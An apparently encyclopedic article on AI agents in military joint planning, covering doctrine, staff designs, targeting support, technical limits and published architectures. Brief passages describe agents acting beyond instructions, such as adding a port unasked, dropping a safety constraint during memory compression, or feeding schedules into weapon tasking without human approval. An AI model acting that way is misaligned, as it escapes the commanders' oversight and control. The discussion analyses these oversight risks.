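# Agentic AI in Military Planning: Scenario Generation and Coordination Across Land, Sea, Air, Space and Cyber

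## Joint planning, AI agents and the terms used for them

Agentic AI in military planning is the use of AI agents to help commanders and their staffs prepare operations. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over several steps, choosing actions, using tools and adjusting to results without a new instruction for each step. Given a commander's order, an agent might draft several plans, run each through a simulation and rewrite the weak ones. In most of the systems that armed forces are now building and testing, a large language model (an AI model trained to predict text) does the reading, reasoning and writing.

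These agents take on joint planning, which combines forces from more than one armed service under one commander. Military staffs already do this work in a fixed order. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026) divides it into seven steps. US forces use almost the same seven, listed under slightly different names in *Joint Planning Process (JPP)*, a commercial guide from The Lightning Press. Both sequences center on the course of action, a candidate plan for achieving the mission.

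### The planning steps

Most of the labour falls to a joint operations planning group, a team of officers from across the headquarters.

| Step | Who does the main work | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Planning initiation | Higher command issues a directive; the planning group frames the problem | Initial planning guidance; warning orders to subordinate commands |
| Mission analysis | Planning group, with the commander personally involved | Restated mission; initial design of the operation; commander's initial intent |
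| Developing courses of action | Planning group; intelligence staff for the adversary's options | A few tentative courses of action |
| Analysing them | The entire staff, with planners from subordinate commands | For each option, an outline concept, a task organisation and a timeline |
| Comparing them | Planning group | A ranked list with a recommendation |
| Choosing one | Commander | A planning directive with the commander's refined intent |
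| Developing the plan | Planning group; the higher commander approves | Concept of operations, then the full operation plan |

In mission analysis the staff works out the task, its limits, the available forces, the assumptions and the risks. NATO teaches staffs to reason from a factor to a deduction to a conclusion. In its example, the factor is that a country's seaports can handle little traffic. The staff deduces that a large, heavy force cannot land there quickly. It concludes that enabling forces must go ahead to expand the ports, that someone must settle their use with the host nation, and that the plan needs alternatives. The staff may fill gaps in the facts with assumptions that are logical, realistic and necessary, but it may not assume away an enemy capability. The step ends with a restated mission (who, what, when, where and why) and a first version of the commander's intent, a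 short statement of the operation's purpose and desired end state.

Work on courses of action begins with the adversary's. Intelligence officers estimate what the other side is most likely to do and what would be most dangerous. A mistake here travels a long way. Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, a South Korean proposal for automating these steps, warn that a manoeuvre plan built on a wrong forecast of the enemy may fail outright. Small teams then sketch their own side's options, and each option has to pass five tests:

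- **Feasibility:** the time, space and resources allow it.
- **Acceptability:** the likely gains justify the costs, including casualties and collateral effects.
- **Completeness and compliance:** it answers who, what, when, where, why and roughly how, and it follows doctrine.
- **Exclusivity:** it differs enough from the other options to make a comparison worthwhile.
- **Suitability:** it accomplishes the mission and keeps to the commander's guidance.

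The staff reworks or drops any option that fails one of these tests. Software could take over more of some tests than others. A program can check much of feasibility against data on ships, ports and fuel, but judging acceptability means deciding whether an objective is worth a given number of lives, which data cannot settle.

In the analysis stage, the staff then tests the remaining options, usually through a wargame, a structured contest in which players make decisions for opposing sides and see the consequences. In the NATO version, each cycle runs from action to reaction to counter-action, followed by an assessment. The staff also plots every force's actions against time in a grid, called the synchronisation matrix, to check whether they fit together. NATO says that wargame results "do not validate or invalidate" a course of action, and that planners should read them as signs of risk and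 opportunity. The same caution seems to apply to the results when a machine plays the game a thousand times.

The commander may accept the recommended option, change it, merge it with another or order a new one. Doctrine only loosely constrains that choice. On the home page of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Electronic Library*, the US military describes its joint doctrine as official advice and the commander's judgment as "paramount in all situations". Once the commander has chosen, the staff writes a concept of operations. After the higher commander approves it, the staff expands it into a more detailed operation plan in the same format. To put forces into action, a headquarters issues an operations order, the formal document that sets out what units must do, when and with what support.

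Much of the appeal of automation comes from how little time each level of command has to plan. When headquarters plan one after another, NATO advises each to use no more than a third of the time available to reach its commander's decision. With 72 hours available, the top headquarters can take 24 and the next one down can take 16 of the remaining 48, which leaves 32 for all the levels below. Levels can also plan in parallel, which is faster, but NATO acknowledges that this needs more coordination and can make the plan less reliable. After the order is issued, the staff keeps revising the plan as circumstances change.

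### Why several domains make planning harder

A domain is one of the five settings of military operations: land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. A plan that uses all five has to coordinate activities with different timescales. NATO separates close from deep operations at 48 hours before combat contact, but some deep operations last months or years. Cyber planners must allow lead time for agencies to coordinate. Planners of long-range fires have to account for how long a weapon takes to get from its origin to its target, and against a fleeting target they can use only what is already at hand.

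Planners in each domain also need different data. Land planners need data on terrain and port capacity. Space planners track hazards to satellites, signal links, ground stations and users, and must work out how far to rely on commercial services. For cyberspace, NATO wants profiles of a system's users and administrators. These records rarely start out in the same format or program. AFCEA, a professional association for military communications and electronics, describes a web-based suite called Joint Planning Services, whose developers set out to fix fragmented workflows and confusion over versions so that planners need not "cobble together outputs from multiple applications".

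Putting everything on one network would not fully solve this, because some of the information must be kept from some participants. NATO requires information-sharing systems to respect the classification and disclosure rules of every party. A planner without clearance for a satellite capability cannot build a plan around it. Neither can an AI agent without access to the relevant files, though its draft may still look complete.

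Legal authority is perhaps the least visible difficulty. A NATO commander may hold different degrees of authority over units from different countries, and governments can attach caveats that restrict how their forces take part. Offensive cyber operations are an extreme case because member states keep operational control of them, so a NATO headquarters can only request a cyber effect, schedule it and keep it from interfering with other activity. A synchronisation matrix might show a cyberattack at 04:00 and an air raid at 04:10 as similar boxes. The commander can order the raid if the air units are under NATO command, but a government must agree to the cyberattack, so a planning system that treats both as available forces will produce a plan that nobody has the authority to carry out.

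### What makes a system an agent

*From Language to Action* (Chowa, Alvi and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on language-model agents, describes systems that observe their surroundings, decide and act in loops that involve planning, memory and tool use. In a hypothetical example, a planner gives an agent the goal of landing 3,000 vehicles by day 20, with unloading to begin after day 10.

1. The language model breaks the goal into smaller tasks: find ports, estimate unloading times, build a schedule.
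2. It sends a query to a tool, here a database of ports, which returns a capacity of 200 vehicles a day for the main port.
3. A scheduling program works out that unloading will take 15 days and finish on day 25, five days late.
4. The agent revises the plan by adding a second port that can take 100 vehicles a day, and runs the schedule again. Unloading now takes ten days and finishes on day 20.
5. It saves the result and goes on to the next task, or stops and hands the planner a draft.

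The agent tried a second port without being told to. This initiative is useful but needs oversight, because the database may be out of date and the host nation may not have agreed to open the port. Designers often add a validator, a program or second agent that checks a proposed plan against rules, data or a simulation. Chowa and colleagues found that single agents often struggle in changing environments, where they must keep track of context, draw on outside memory and adapt their use of tools all at once. One response is a multi-agent system, in which several language models take specialised roles and exchange results.

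A simple chatbot returns one reply to each prompt, and the person decides what to do next. The same language model can power a chatbot or an agent, but the software around an agent's model gives it tools, memory and permission to continue without a new prompt. Many products sold as chatbots now run agent loops too, so the label matters less than how many steps the system takes between human inputs.

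Older planning aids follow rules that programmers write from doctrine and expert knowledge. Park and colleagues describe them as highly reliable and interpretable, because a user can trace an output back to the rule behind it. They work less well in situations the rules do not cover. A language-model agent can work from an order in ordinary prose and propose something no programmer anticipated, but its errors are harder to trace.

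Once a person activates an autonomous weapon, it can select and attack targets without further human action. A planning agent produces text, maps and schedules, and is usually a decision-support system, meaning software that informs or recommends while a person keeps the formal decision. Before its output leads to any use of force, a commander normally approves the plan, a headquarters issues the order, and a unit carries it out. This separation between planning and force depends on how engineers connect the software. If an agent's schedule goes straight into the tasking system of armed drones without anyone approving it, the agent has become part of a weapon system, whatever its developer calls it. The separation also weakens if the people in the chain accept the agent's output without enough checking, which researchers call automation bias.

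### Scenarios, courses of action and target recommendations

Planning agents can produce three outputs that people often confuse, and the consequences of an error differ for each.

A scenario describes the forces, places, events and constraints that people will train on or test a plan against. An example is "An adversary closes the strait while two of the three ports are under repair." A scenario doesn't commit anyone to anything. An implausible one mostly wastes its users' time, but it can also teach them the wrong lesson.

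A course of action describes what one's own side would do about a situation. NATO defines it as the employment of specific forces in a sequence of actions within an assigned area. For the closed strait, one course of action might land the force at the remaining port and move it overland, while another might clear the strait first. A flaw in a course of action can send units to the wrong place, but only if it goes unnoticed when the options are compared, when the commander decides and when the plan is written.

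A target recommendation names a person, object or place to attack, or ranks several of them. NATO runs joint targeting as its own cycle alongside planning, and lists proposed target categories and target sets as a separate product of the last planning step. An error in a target recommendation can kill the wrong people, and fewer stages remain for someone to catch it. Park and colleagues cite reports that the US military's Maven Smart System, an intelligence analysis platform, uses Anthropic's language model Claude to help prioritise potential targets. Evidence about this use, which is target recommendation, is not enough to judge how well a language model drafts a campaign plan.

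In practice the categories overlap. NATO planners identify the adversary's high-value targets when they estimate its options, and high pay-off targets when they analyse their own. An agent built to write courses of action may therefore also produce a list of targets, even if no one designed it as a targeting tool.

### From rules to language models

The first computer aids for this work were rule-based. Park and colleagues describe expert systems for military situation assessment, which used one body of knowledge to pick out relevant hypotheses and another to evaluate them, and case-based systems that helped train command staffs in standard procedures. Researchers also built "agent-based" models of land combat, some of which represented leadership, morale and training. "Agent" had an older meaning in these models. It referred to a simulated soldier or unit, not a program that planned for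 a real headquarters. Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error against a score, then succeeded in games. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and its AlphaStar reached grandmaster level in the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019. Games suit this method because they have a clear winner and can be played as many times as the computer can run them. To use it for military planning, someone has to build a simulator and decide what counts as winning.

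Language models let planning software start from the directives, intelligence reports, doctrine and orders that staffs already work with. Developers had mostly used these models to generate or interpret text inside larger programs, but from about 2023 many researchers began to wrap them in agent loops. Chowa and colleagues selected 108 papers published between 2023 and 2025, most of them from 2024 and 2025, and counted 46 from China and 42 from the United States. Military experiments soon followed. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) write in *AI Command and Staff* that the US Army and private companies have spent several years trying generative AI in planning events and command exercises. It is hard to judge from outside how mature the resulting systems are. Park and colleagues, one of whom works at South Korea's defence ministry and another at its defence research agency, found few public technical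 details or tests of systems that automate the whole process.

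## Arguments for and against giving planning work to agents

Outsiders have had few finished planning agents to test, so much of the debate about them still relies on reasoning rather than test results. Supporters expect agents to let smaller staffs plan faster, find options that people would miss and spend less time copying figures between spreadsheets. Critics question whether faster planning leads to better decisions, and one argument from computer science is that agents built on language models must fail once a task is hard enough.

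### Smaller, faster staffs

The most detailed proposal is *Rethink Napoleonic Staff* (Jensen and Strohmeyer, 2025), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. It argues that a modern headquarters still divides its work into much the same sections as Napoleon's did. The sections grew as new domains brought in more information, which made headquarters slower to coordinate. In American University's *AI is About to Radically Alter Military Command Structures* (2025), Jensen points out that large command posts are also easy to find and hit, citing Russian losses in Ukraine.

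The CSIS report describes three replacement designs. In the Networked Staff, each section keeps its function and gains an agent. The intelligence agent might predict an enemy advance and pass the prediction to the fires agent, which looks for targets and checks ammunition stocks while officers review the results. In the Relational Staff, each cluster of agents writes a complete plan, and a commander chooses one. One cluster might plan to wear an attacker down in difficult terrain, and another to strike first. This design needs the fewest people, but it fails if the commander lacks the experience to ask good questions. In the Adaptive Staff, a small team drafts plans with a planning agent, and operations agents keep correcting the drafts against current readiness, supplies and enemy movements, so planning is continuous and the commander's options keep changing.

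Jensen and Strohmeyer compared the designs in three campaigns drawn from Chinese military doctrine: a blockade, a series of precise strikes on targets such as command centres and supply hubs, and an amphibious landing. They relied largely on language models for the comparison. The team gathered more than 200 texts on doctrine, staff history and the sociology behind the designs, then gave the same prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which described how each staff would cope and scored it. About ten experienced officers discussed the models' answers in each of three workshops in the winter of 2024.

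| Scenario | Networked | Relational | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blockade | 3.37 | 3.60 | 4.07 |
| Firepower strike | 4.10 | 3.50 | 4.40 |
| Landing | 3.30 | 4.60 | 4.23 |
| Overall, as reported | 3.59 | 3.90 | 4.39 |

The authors prefer the Adaptive Staff because its feedback loops keep the plan up to date with events, and because a command that can rearrange itself gives an enemy no single set of targets to destroy. They suggest that the Relational Staff did better against a landing because that defence depends more on human judgment and coordination. But their key findings rank the Adaptive Staff first in every scenario, as does Jensen's American University article. The Adaptive Staff's overall score also looks wrong, because its three scenario scores average 4.23, not 4.39, although it leads on either figure. The other two staffs' averages match their overall scores.

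The differences between the designs are statistically significant, but this means only that the models' ratings varied by more than chance would explain, not that real staffs would perform differently. The scoring also left out conventional staffs, so it gives no evidence that any of the three designs would outperform the one in use. Jensen and Strohmeyer call the results "only illustrative".

The study's backers had an interest in its findings. Jensen and Strohmeyer disclose in *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, CSIS's online summary of the report, that the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office of the US Department of Defense (now the Department of War) supported the study. Strohmeyer once directed a series of command experiments at that office, and the report's first recommendation is to build on them. He now works for Scale AI, whose Donovan platform the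 team used. Scale AI advertises that its military agents cut decision time from days to minutes.

### Options that people would miss

Rich Farnell and Kira Coffey, fellows at Harvard, make a broader case in the Belfer Center's *AI's New Frontier in War Planning* (2024). They argue that an agent could weigh political, logistical and military factors together, and consider the enemy's likely response when planners under stress forget to. They also expect it to reduce groupthink and the wish to please superiors. Once the commander has chosen a plan, the agent could draft the resulting orders, which they say would save "hundreds of man-hours" in each cycle. The article, a commentary that lists no funder, gives no calculation or experiment to support that figure.

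Agents could reduce groupthink or add to it. A language model has no career to protect, but several agents built on one model may overlook the same things. Jensen and Strohmeyer warn that a model's training could sway a staff's decisions as much as a well-made briefing slide does.

*Beyond Linear Planning* (Liikola and Blomvall, 2025), published in a journal from the US Marine Corps University's press, argues for using agents to change how officers think about war. Liikola and Blomvall, both officers, argue that planners who split a conflict into fixed phases and manageable parts can miss an attack that fits none of their categories. In February 2014, Russian special forces without insignia seized Crimea's parliament. Western media were still calling them "armed gunmen" more than two weeks later, and a rigged referendum took place within 19 days. Liikola and Blomvall think a team of agents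 might have recognised the risk beforehand, or at least identified the operation sooner.

Liikola and Blomvall's case rests on theory and history, and hindsight makes the Crimean operation look easier to recognise than it was. They concede that even planning with many agents might not have prevented it. In another of their examples, Israel recovered from a surprise attack in 1973 because its forces improvised. They do cite an experiment on emergency response by Nathan McNeese and colleagues, in which teams that included an AI worked more efficiently and had better shared awareness of the situation than all-human teams, but felt less of a shared understanding. They also warn that commanders who use AI mainly to simplify data will bring back the rigid planning they want to escape. That risk seems real, because a busy commander is likely to ask for a short menu of clear options.

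### Routine coordination

In *Beyond Targeting*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) make a narrower and more practical argument. They discuss decision-support systems in general, not only agents, and look for work that is slow because people must gather scattered data.

One of Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco's two cases is supplying artillery units with ammunition. Staffs forecast how much each unit will fire, collect reports of what it has left, place an order and plan the deliveries. The stock reports are reputed to be incomplete and inaccurate, and much of the coordination happens by voice, email and chat. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco would extend the Maven system, which already holds the target lists that drive demand. Maven would keep a continuously updated ammunition order for a commander to approve,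 and plan delivery routes much as parcel companies do.

The other case is the joint air tasking cycle, which produces each day's orders for air missions. Planners match weapons to targets, aircraft to weapons, and crews, escorts and refuelling tankers to aircraft, often for hundreds of targets. The cycle takes 72 hours even when everything works.

| Stage | Hours before missions begin | Work | Proposed help from software |
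|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives and guidance | 72 to 60 | Turn strategy into direction for air forces | Outside the study |
| Target development | 60 to 36 | Nominate and rank targets | One shared database instead of separate spreadsheets and slides |
| Weapons and allocation | 48 to 18 | Match weapons and aircraft to targets; build a schedule | Show what is available; draft the schedule |
| Order production | 18 to 12 | Write the air tasking order and supporting instructions | Generate the documents, with versions for partner countries |

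A separate process can send a few alert aircraft against unexpected targets, but it can't handle a commander's request to move dozens of planned targets forward by a day or two. One author saw this repeatedly frustrate General Tommy Franks, who commanded the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco argue by analogy because the tools they propose do not exist. Using Maven in 2022, a US Army corps needed 20 people for targeting work that had taken 2,000 in Iraq in 2003, and they expect similar gains elsewhere. Much else had changed since 2003, and moving shells is a different job from choosing targets. Still, they describe the work in enough detail for someone to test the claim. They expect the main obstacle to be access to data, much of which is in individual units' spreadsheets and slides.

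### Whether speed is what planners lack

In an earlier CSET brief, *AI for Military Decision-Making*, Probasco, Toner and colleagues (2025) urged armed forces to balance enthusiasm for these systems against an understanding of their limits. An obvious limit is that faster drafting only helps where drafting causes the delay. The air tasking cycle gives a rough idea of how much time software could save. The three stages where it could help run from 60 to 12 hours before the first missions. If software did all of that work instantly, the cycle would be much shorter but would still take 24 hours rather than minutes, with 12 hours for guidance at the start and 12 between the finished order and the first missions.

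Other delays have causes outside the software. An agent can't make a government approve a cyber operation faster. If a unit reports its ammunition late or incorrectly, an agent will produce a delivery plan sooner, but the plan will still be bad.

Delay can also be useful in a crisis. Jensen and Strohmeyer acknowledge this for the early days of a blockade, when the rules for using force may be unclear and a local clash could start a wider war. They cite the restraint of Soviet submarine commanders in the Cuban Missile Crisis, and say that the Relational Staff, in which people choose between plans, would offer a safeguard that the Adaptive Staff may lack. They still recommend the Adaptive Staff because they think speed and adaptability matter more once fighting spreads.

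The best argument for speed may be that it gives people more time to think. Under NATO's one-third rule, a top headquarters with 72 hours available takes 24 of them. If it could finish in 12, the levels below would have another 12 hours to share. Jensen suggests in the American University article that staffs could use the time they save to ask "what if" questions. It is uncertain whether they would do so in a war. According to the Belfer Center commentary, an adversary with faster planning would outmanoeuvre US forces. A commander who believes that will be tempted to use the spare hours to attack sooner.

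### What a staff learns by planning

A well-written plan can hide an unresolved disagreement. Suppose operations officers want to advance before the enemy digs in, while logistics officers want to wait for fuel. In a meeting, they have to resolve this themselves or ask the commander to decide. An agent may avoid the choice by writing that the force will "advance rapidly while ensuring sustainment". Designers can reduce the problem by making agents list the drawbacks of each option or write competing plans. Someone still has to read the output critically, and Jensen says in the American University article that many untrained users treat a model as a substitute for thinking.

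Officers benefit from arguing over a plan in meetings, apart from the plan they produce. Jensen and Strohmeyer cite the adage that "plans are worthless but planning is priceless", and accept that agents put this benefit at risk. Officers who have worked through a plan know why the reserve is where it is and which assumption worried the intelligence section, so they can adapt when the plan fails. This matters even more for the staffs that CSIS proposes, in which a small number of officers would take over when an enemy cuts the network. They would find that hard if agents had done most of the planning until then.

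This objection is stronger for some uses than for others. An officer probably learns little from typing radio frequencies into an air tasking order, but a good deal from working out why a port can't support the planned force. Armies could automate the typing and keep people on mission analysis, although a headquarters under pressure to shrink may not keep enough of them.

There is also little data on war for agents to draw on. Foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most agents, contain more knowledge of pop culture than of war, according to the American University article. Scale AI advertises models with about 4,000 years of knowledge across all domains, but a record that long can still contain few comparable cases. No past campaign, for example, shows how a landing on Taiwan would go with today's missiles, drones and cyberattacks. Developers can supply doctrine, but it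 describes how a force intends to fight. They can also generate practice data in simulators, but these carry their builders' assumptions. This gap weakens the hope that agents will spot unprecedented attacks, because the record lacks the warning signs of those attacks too.

### The argument from computational complexity

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, argue that a language model can't reliably do a task that needs more computation than the model performs. More data would not answer this objection. Varin Sikka is at Stanford University, and Vishal Sikka is at VianAI Systems. The paper cites VianAI's work among possible remedies.

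A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each one as a list of *d* numbers. To process *N* tokens, it compares them with one another, which takes roughly *N*² × *d* arithmetic operations. This total depends on the length of the text, not the difficulty of the question. Sikka and Sikka found that a small Llama model performed 109,243,372,873 operations on each 17-token prompt they gave it, whether the prompt was a question about renewable energy or an algebra problem.

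Some tasks need more steps than this. Hartmanis and Stearns published a proof in 1965 that, whatever the time limit, there are problems a computer can solve only with substantially more time. The Sikkas conclude from this that a model, or an agent built on one, "will unavoidably hallucinate" if its prompt contains a task whose number of steps grows with the cube of the task's size or faster. They count answers that are right by luck as hallucinations. They add that one agent can't in general verify another's work. If an agent claims to have found the shortest convoy route through 20 depots, comparing it with every alternative means examining 19!/2 routes, or about 6 × 10¹⁶.

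A model does a fixed amount of work in one pass, so it can't complete a task in one pass that needs more. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) contains a related proof that a single layer of such a model can't reliably chain two lookups, such as finding a person's grandparent in a family tree, if the tree is large enough. A planner's question about which port supplies the depot that serves a given brigade requires the same kind of chain.

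The theorem's wording is too strong, though. If the size of the task, *n*, is smaller than *N*, *n*³ can exceed *N*² × *d* only when *N* is larger than *d*. For a model with *d* = 4,000, a cubic task in a prompt of 3,000 tokens fits roughly within the budget, though the model may still get it wrong. The 1965 theorem also proves that hard problems exist but doesn't show which planning tasks are among them.

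Agents also run the model many times. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and each new token joins the text it works from. If a 100-token prompt leads to 9,900 tokens of reasoning, *N* grows from 100 to 10,000 and *N*² × *d* grows 10,000-fold. Sikka and Sikka doubt that this solves the problem. They argue that each step still has the same limit, and that models have too few reasoning tokens for many complex tasks, but they call this view intuitive and leave a rigorous analysis for later. The first argument is weak, because every computer does long calculations by repeating limited steps. The second is correct for tasks where the number of steps grows very quickly. They cite the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle that takes 1,023 moves with ten discs and more than a million with 20. No human staff could write out a million moves in time either, but a model could write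 a short program to do it.

External tools avoid more of the problem. A scheduling program can run for as long as it needs, and the language model only has to describe the task to it correctly. Errors are then likely to come from that description. If the model leaves out the rule that large ships can't use one of the berths, the program's schedule will fit the description but may send a large ship to that berth. Sikka and Sikka say that developers are building composite systems to ease the limits, and accept that several models together can do more than one. Their proof therefore applies far better to a model working alone than to the agents that armed forces actually build.

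Outside checking works if the question is whether a plan is feasible rather than whether it is the best possible. A program can check that a convoy route reaches every depot on time with enough fuel by testing each requirement in turn, while proving that no shorter route exists may take an enormous search. Doctrine calls for a feasible course of action, not a provably perfect one, so a validator can do much of the checking.

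### How far results from software carry over

Recent measurements show little sign of a fixed ceiling on AI capabilities. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimate a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In METR's original results, the horizon of the leading models doubled every four months. The 2026 update adds much longer tasks and finds that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The tasks mostly involve software.

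The trend is more certain than the exact horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, an error in the estimates of human working time could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Everyday work may also be harder than the tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found that for the length of task that models complete 80% of the time, estimates extrapolated from METR's results were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure for its own internal work and 41 times longer than Google's. Even 80% is a low standard for a plan with many parts. If ten separate pieces of work each have an 80% chance of being right, all ten will be right only about one time in nine.

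Models do worse where success depends on judgment. METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing a wargame that exposes the weak point in a plan is probably closer to these tasks than to programming. Other planning work is more like programming. A program can check whether an air tasking order sends two formations to the same tanker at the same time, and an agent can correct the order and try again. The agent has no similar check for whether the aircraft should attack their assigned targets.

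## Published designs for planning across several domains

Little detail about military planning software is public, so the fullest descriptions come from researchers' proposals. Two proposals from 2026, one South Korean and one Brazilian, cover most of the planning process rather than a single task. Both are designs on paper, with no field results and no reported working prototype. They show which jobs their designers would give to a language model, an ordinary program or a person, and where the parts might not fit together.

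### How the parts fit together

Most published designs combine some version of seven parts:

1. **Data intake:** Programs collect orders, sensor reports, maps and stock records, and convert them into formats that the rest of the system can read.
2. **Shared picture:** The system merges this data into one record of where forces are and what state they are in.
3. **Specialist agents:** Each agent plans one domain or function, such as shipping or air transport, with its own tools and access rights.
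4. **Coordinating agent:** This agent, often called an orchestrator, splits the commander's request into tasks, hands them out and combines the results.
5. **Simulation:** A model of the operation runs the combined plan against an adversary, the weather or a breakdown.
6. **Validator:** This checks fixed requirements, such as fuel, distances and legal authority.
7. **Human approval:** A commander accepts, changes or rejects the result.

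A plan that fails in the simulation or is rejected by the validator goes back to the coordinating agent for another attempt. Researchers have tried parts of this arrangement in simulators, with systems such as COA-GPT and *IFPV* (2026). *IFPV* uses agents called Pathfinder, Analyst, Planner and Validator.

The connections between agents are a weak point. In ordinary software, engineers decide in advance what one part will send to another, but agents often send each other prose that the receiving agent has to interpret. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, describe a hypothetical planner with separate agents for supply, strikes and intelligence collection. Each returns a sound answer, but the three answers assume different force positions and timelines. Testing each agent separately would not reveal the conflict,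 because it appears only when the orchestrator combines their work. Officers on a human staff would find some of these conflicts by talking to each other, but the orchestrator replaces those conversations.

Designers can reduce the problem by making every agent fill in the same fields, such as unit, place, start time, finish time and source. This is harder when the agents come from different companies, so the US Air Force has software for combining vendors' tools.

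The shared picture can also go wrong without anyone changing the software. Richard and colleagues warn that an officer who takes over a watch may inherit the system's inferences mixed in with real observations. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents that do long tasks, describes how agents that compress their history to save space can delete a safety constraint that no recent step has needed. A planning agent might lose an instruction to keep convoys off the hospital road this way. Putting such a rule in the validator as well would be safer, because compression can't remove it there.

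It is unclear how much the extra agents help. Richard and colleagues cite an analysis of ten recent ways of coordinating agents. For seven of them, the reported effects were smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. *The Horizon Gap* also covers theoretical work suggesting that agents with different roles may take nearly identical actions if their instructions add too little to what the underlying model already tends to do. Calling one copy of a model the "naval agent" may therefore achieve little unless it also gets naval data and tools.

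### The South Korean architecture

Park and colleagues assign a technique to each step of doctrine. They prefer this to one large model that turns raw data directly into a plan, because commanders and staff could trace a recommendation back through the steps. Before and during planning, the system analyzes the terrain, weather and enemy, which armies call intelligence preparation of the battlefield. The first four rows of the table cover this analysis, and the last four cover planning.

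| Stage | Proposed technique | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Define the battlespace | Simple rules applied to stored data | The area of operations and nearby areas that could affect it |
| Analyse terrain and weather | Image analysis of digital maps, with weather data added in layers | A map of routes, obstacles and key ground |
| Assess the enemy | A generative model that combines enemy doctrine, terrain and live sightings | A map of known and estimated enemy positions |
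| Predict the enemy's actions | A plan generator trained on enemy doctrine | Enemy courses of action, ranked by likelihood and threat |
| Analyse the mission | A language model that reads the higher headquarters' order | Tasks, constraints and a mission statement |
| Develop courses of action | AI that combines routes, enemy positions and available forces | Several candidate plans |
| Analyse them | An AI wargame | Estimated chances of success and losses |
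| Select one | A comparison with explanations | A recommendation to the commander |

The system processes incoming images and video with computer vision, speech and text with language models, and readings that arrive over time with recurrent neural networks, which are built for sequences. It then fuses the results and keeps updating the enemy map.

The design uses the language model mainly for mission analysis. If a unit is ordered to secure an objective, the model would extract that task from the order and infer an unstated one, such as securing the road to the objective. Park and colleagues think this step needs the most precision, because misreading the mission is likely to lead to flawed courses of action.

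The enemy map involves more guesswork. In Park and colleagues' example, enemy doctrine puts command posts on high ground along the main line of attack, and artillery behind hills. The software fits this template to the real terrain, corrects it with sightings and then estimates where the unseen units are. Solid lines mark observed units, and dashed lines mark estimated ones. For this step, they suggest generative adversarial networks, in which one model produces examples and another tries to tell them from real ones. That method rewards maps that look realistic, even if they are wrong, and an enemy that has departed from its doctrine could be somewhere else. The distinction between observed and estimated units would also be lost if a later stage, such as a wargame, treated every unit on the map as real.

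To illustrate the next step, Park and colleagues describe a battalion that has to take a hill and a road. They say that with good data on routes, enemy positions and friendly forces, current AI can generate every possible course of action. This claim is too strong, because even ten units that can each take one of four routes at one of six start times have about 63 trillion combinations. A commander needs only a few options that differ in important ways, and choosing those well is harder than generating a long list.

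The wargame tests the candidate plans only against the enemy's most likely course of action, whereas doctrine also has staffs consider the most dangerous one. A plan could therefore rank first and still fail if the enemy did something less likely. Adding a second run would be easier than addressing the proposal's reuse of one model, retrained on enemy doctrine, to generate plans for both sides. If that model's estimate of how long it takes to cross a river is wrong, both sides' plans may contain the same error, and the result could still look reasonable.

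The simulation's level of detail depends on the headquarters. For large formations, it would put whole units on a grid and give each a combat-power score. For a company or battalion, it could represent individual weapons. This keeps the calculation manageable, but a plan that works on the coarse grid may depend on a bridge the grid does not show.

Park and colleagues intend the system to cover land, sea, air, cyberspace and the electromagnetic spectrum, but their main worked example is a ground attack. They don't explain how the software would time a cyber operation to fit that attack. They describe a fully autonomous decision-making model as a significant challenge at present, and say that human commanders should always have final authority because lives are at stake. They leave testing to future simulation experiments.

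### The Brazilian proposal

Braga, Barbieri and colleagues (2026), in *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making*, organise their design by type of request instead of by doctrinal step. The team, based at the Instituto Tecnológico de Aeronáutica in São José dos Campos, argues that military AI now consists mostly of isolated tools. One program identifies a target, another estimates its position, and a person has to combine the results.

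In the Brazilian design, an officer sends a request to an "orchestration core", which divides it among specialist agents with restricted access to data and tools. The agents support decisions, for example by comparing supply routes, and analyse the situation, including gaps in sensor coverage. They also study the feasibility of purchases and other long-term choices, and suggest countermeasures such as changing a ship's course or isolating part of a computer network.

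Braga and colleagues treat countermeasures with the most caution. Agents may suggest and rank them, but the design rules out autonomous kinetic or offensive action. Any recommendation that could affect operational or weapon systems has to pass through a human-approval gate. The agents' freedom also depends on where they are working:

| Level | Data the agent can use | What it may do |
|---|---|---|
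| Administrative | Non-sensitive logistics, finance and maintenance records | Search and compile with the most freedom, but produce only reports and analyses |
| Strategic | Consolidated intelligence and high-level plans | Write analyses and scenarios for general officers and the defence ministry |
| Operational | Command data for the whole theatre | Propose courses of action for the operational commander's approval |
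| Tactical | Potentially live data from a platform or unit | Issue alerts and suggestions, while people control any effect on weapons |

Agents limited to suggesting and ranking still have a lot of influence. If an agent ranks 40 radar contacts and an officer has time to examine ten, the agent has in effect decided which 30 the officer will not examine. The approval gate also comes late in the process. Suppose an administrative agent compiles a readiness report that wrongly lists a ship as repaired. The report changes no operational system, so it needs no approval, but an operational agent may later build a plan around that ship. To catch the error, the officer who approves the plan would have to question a record that looks routine.

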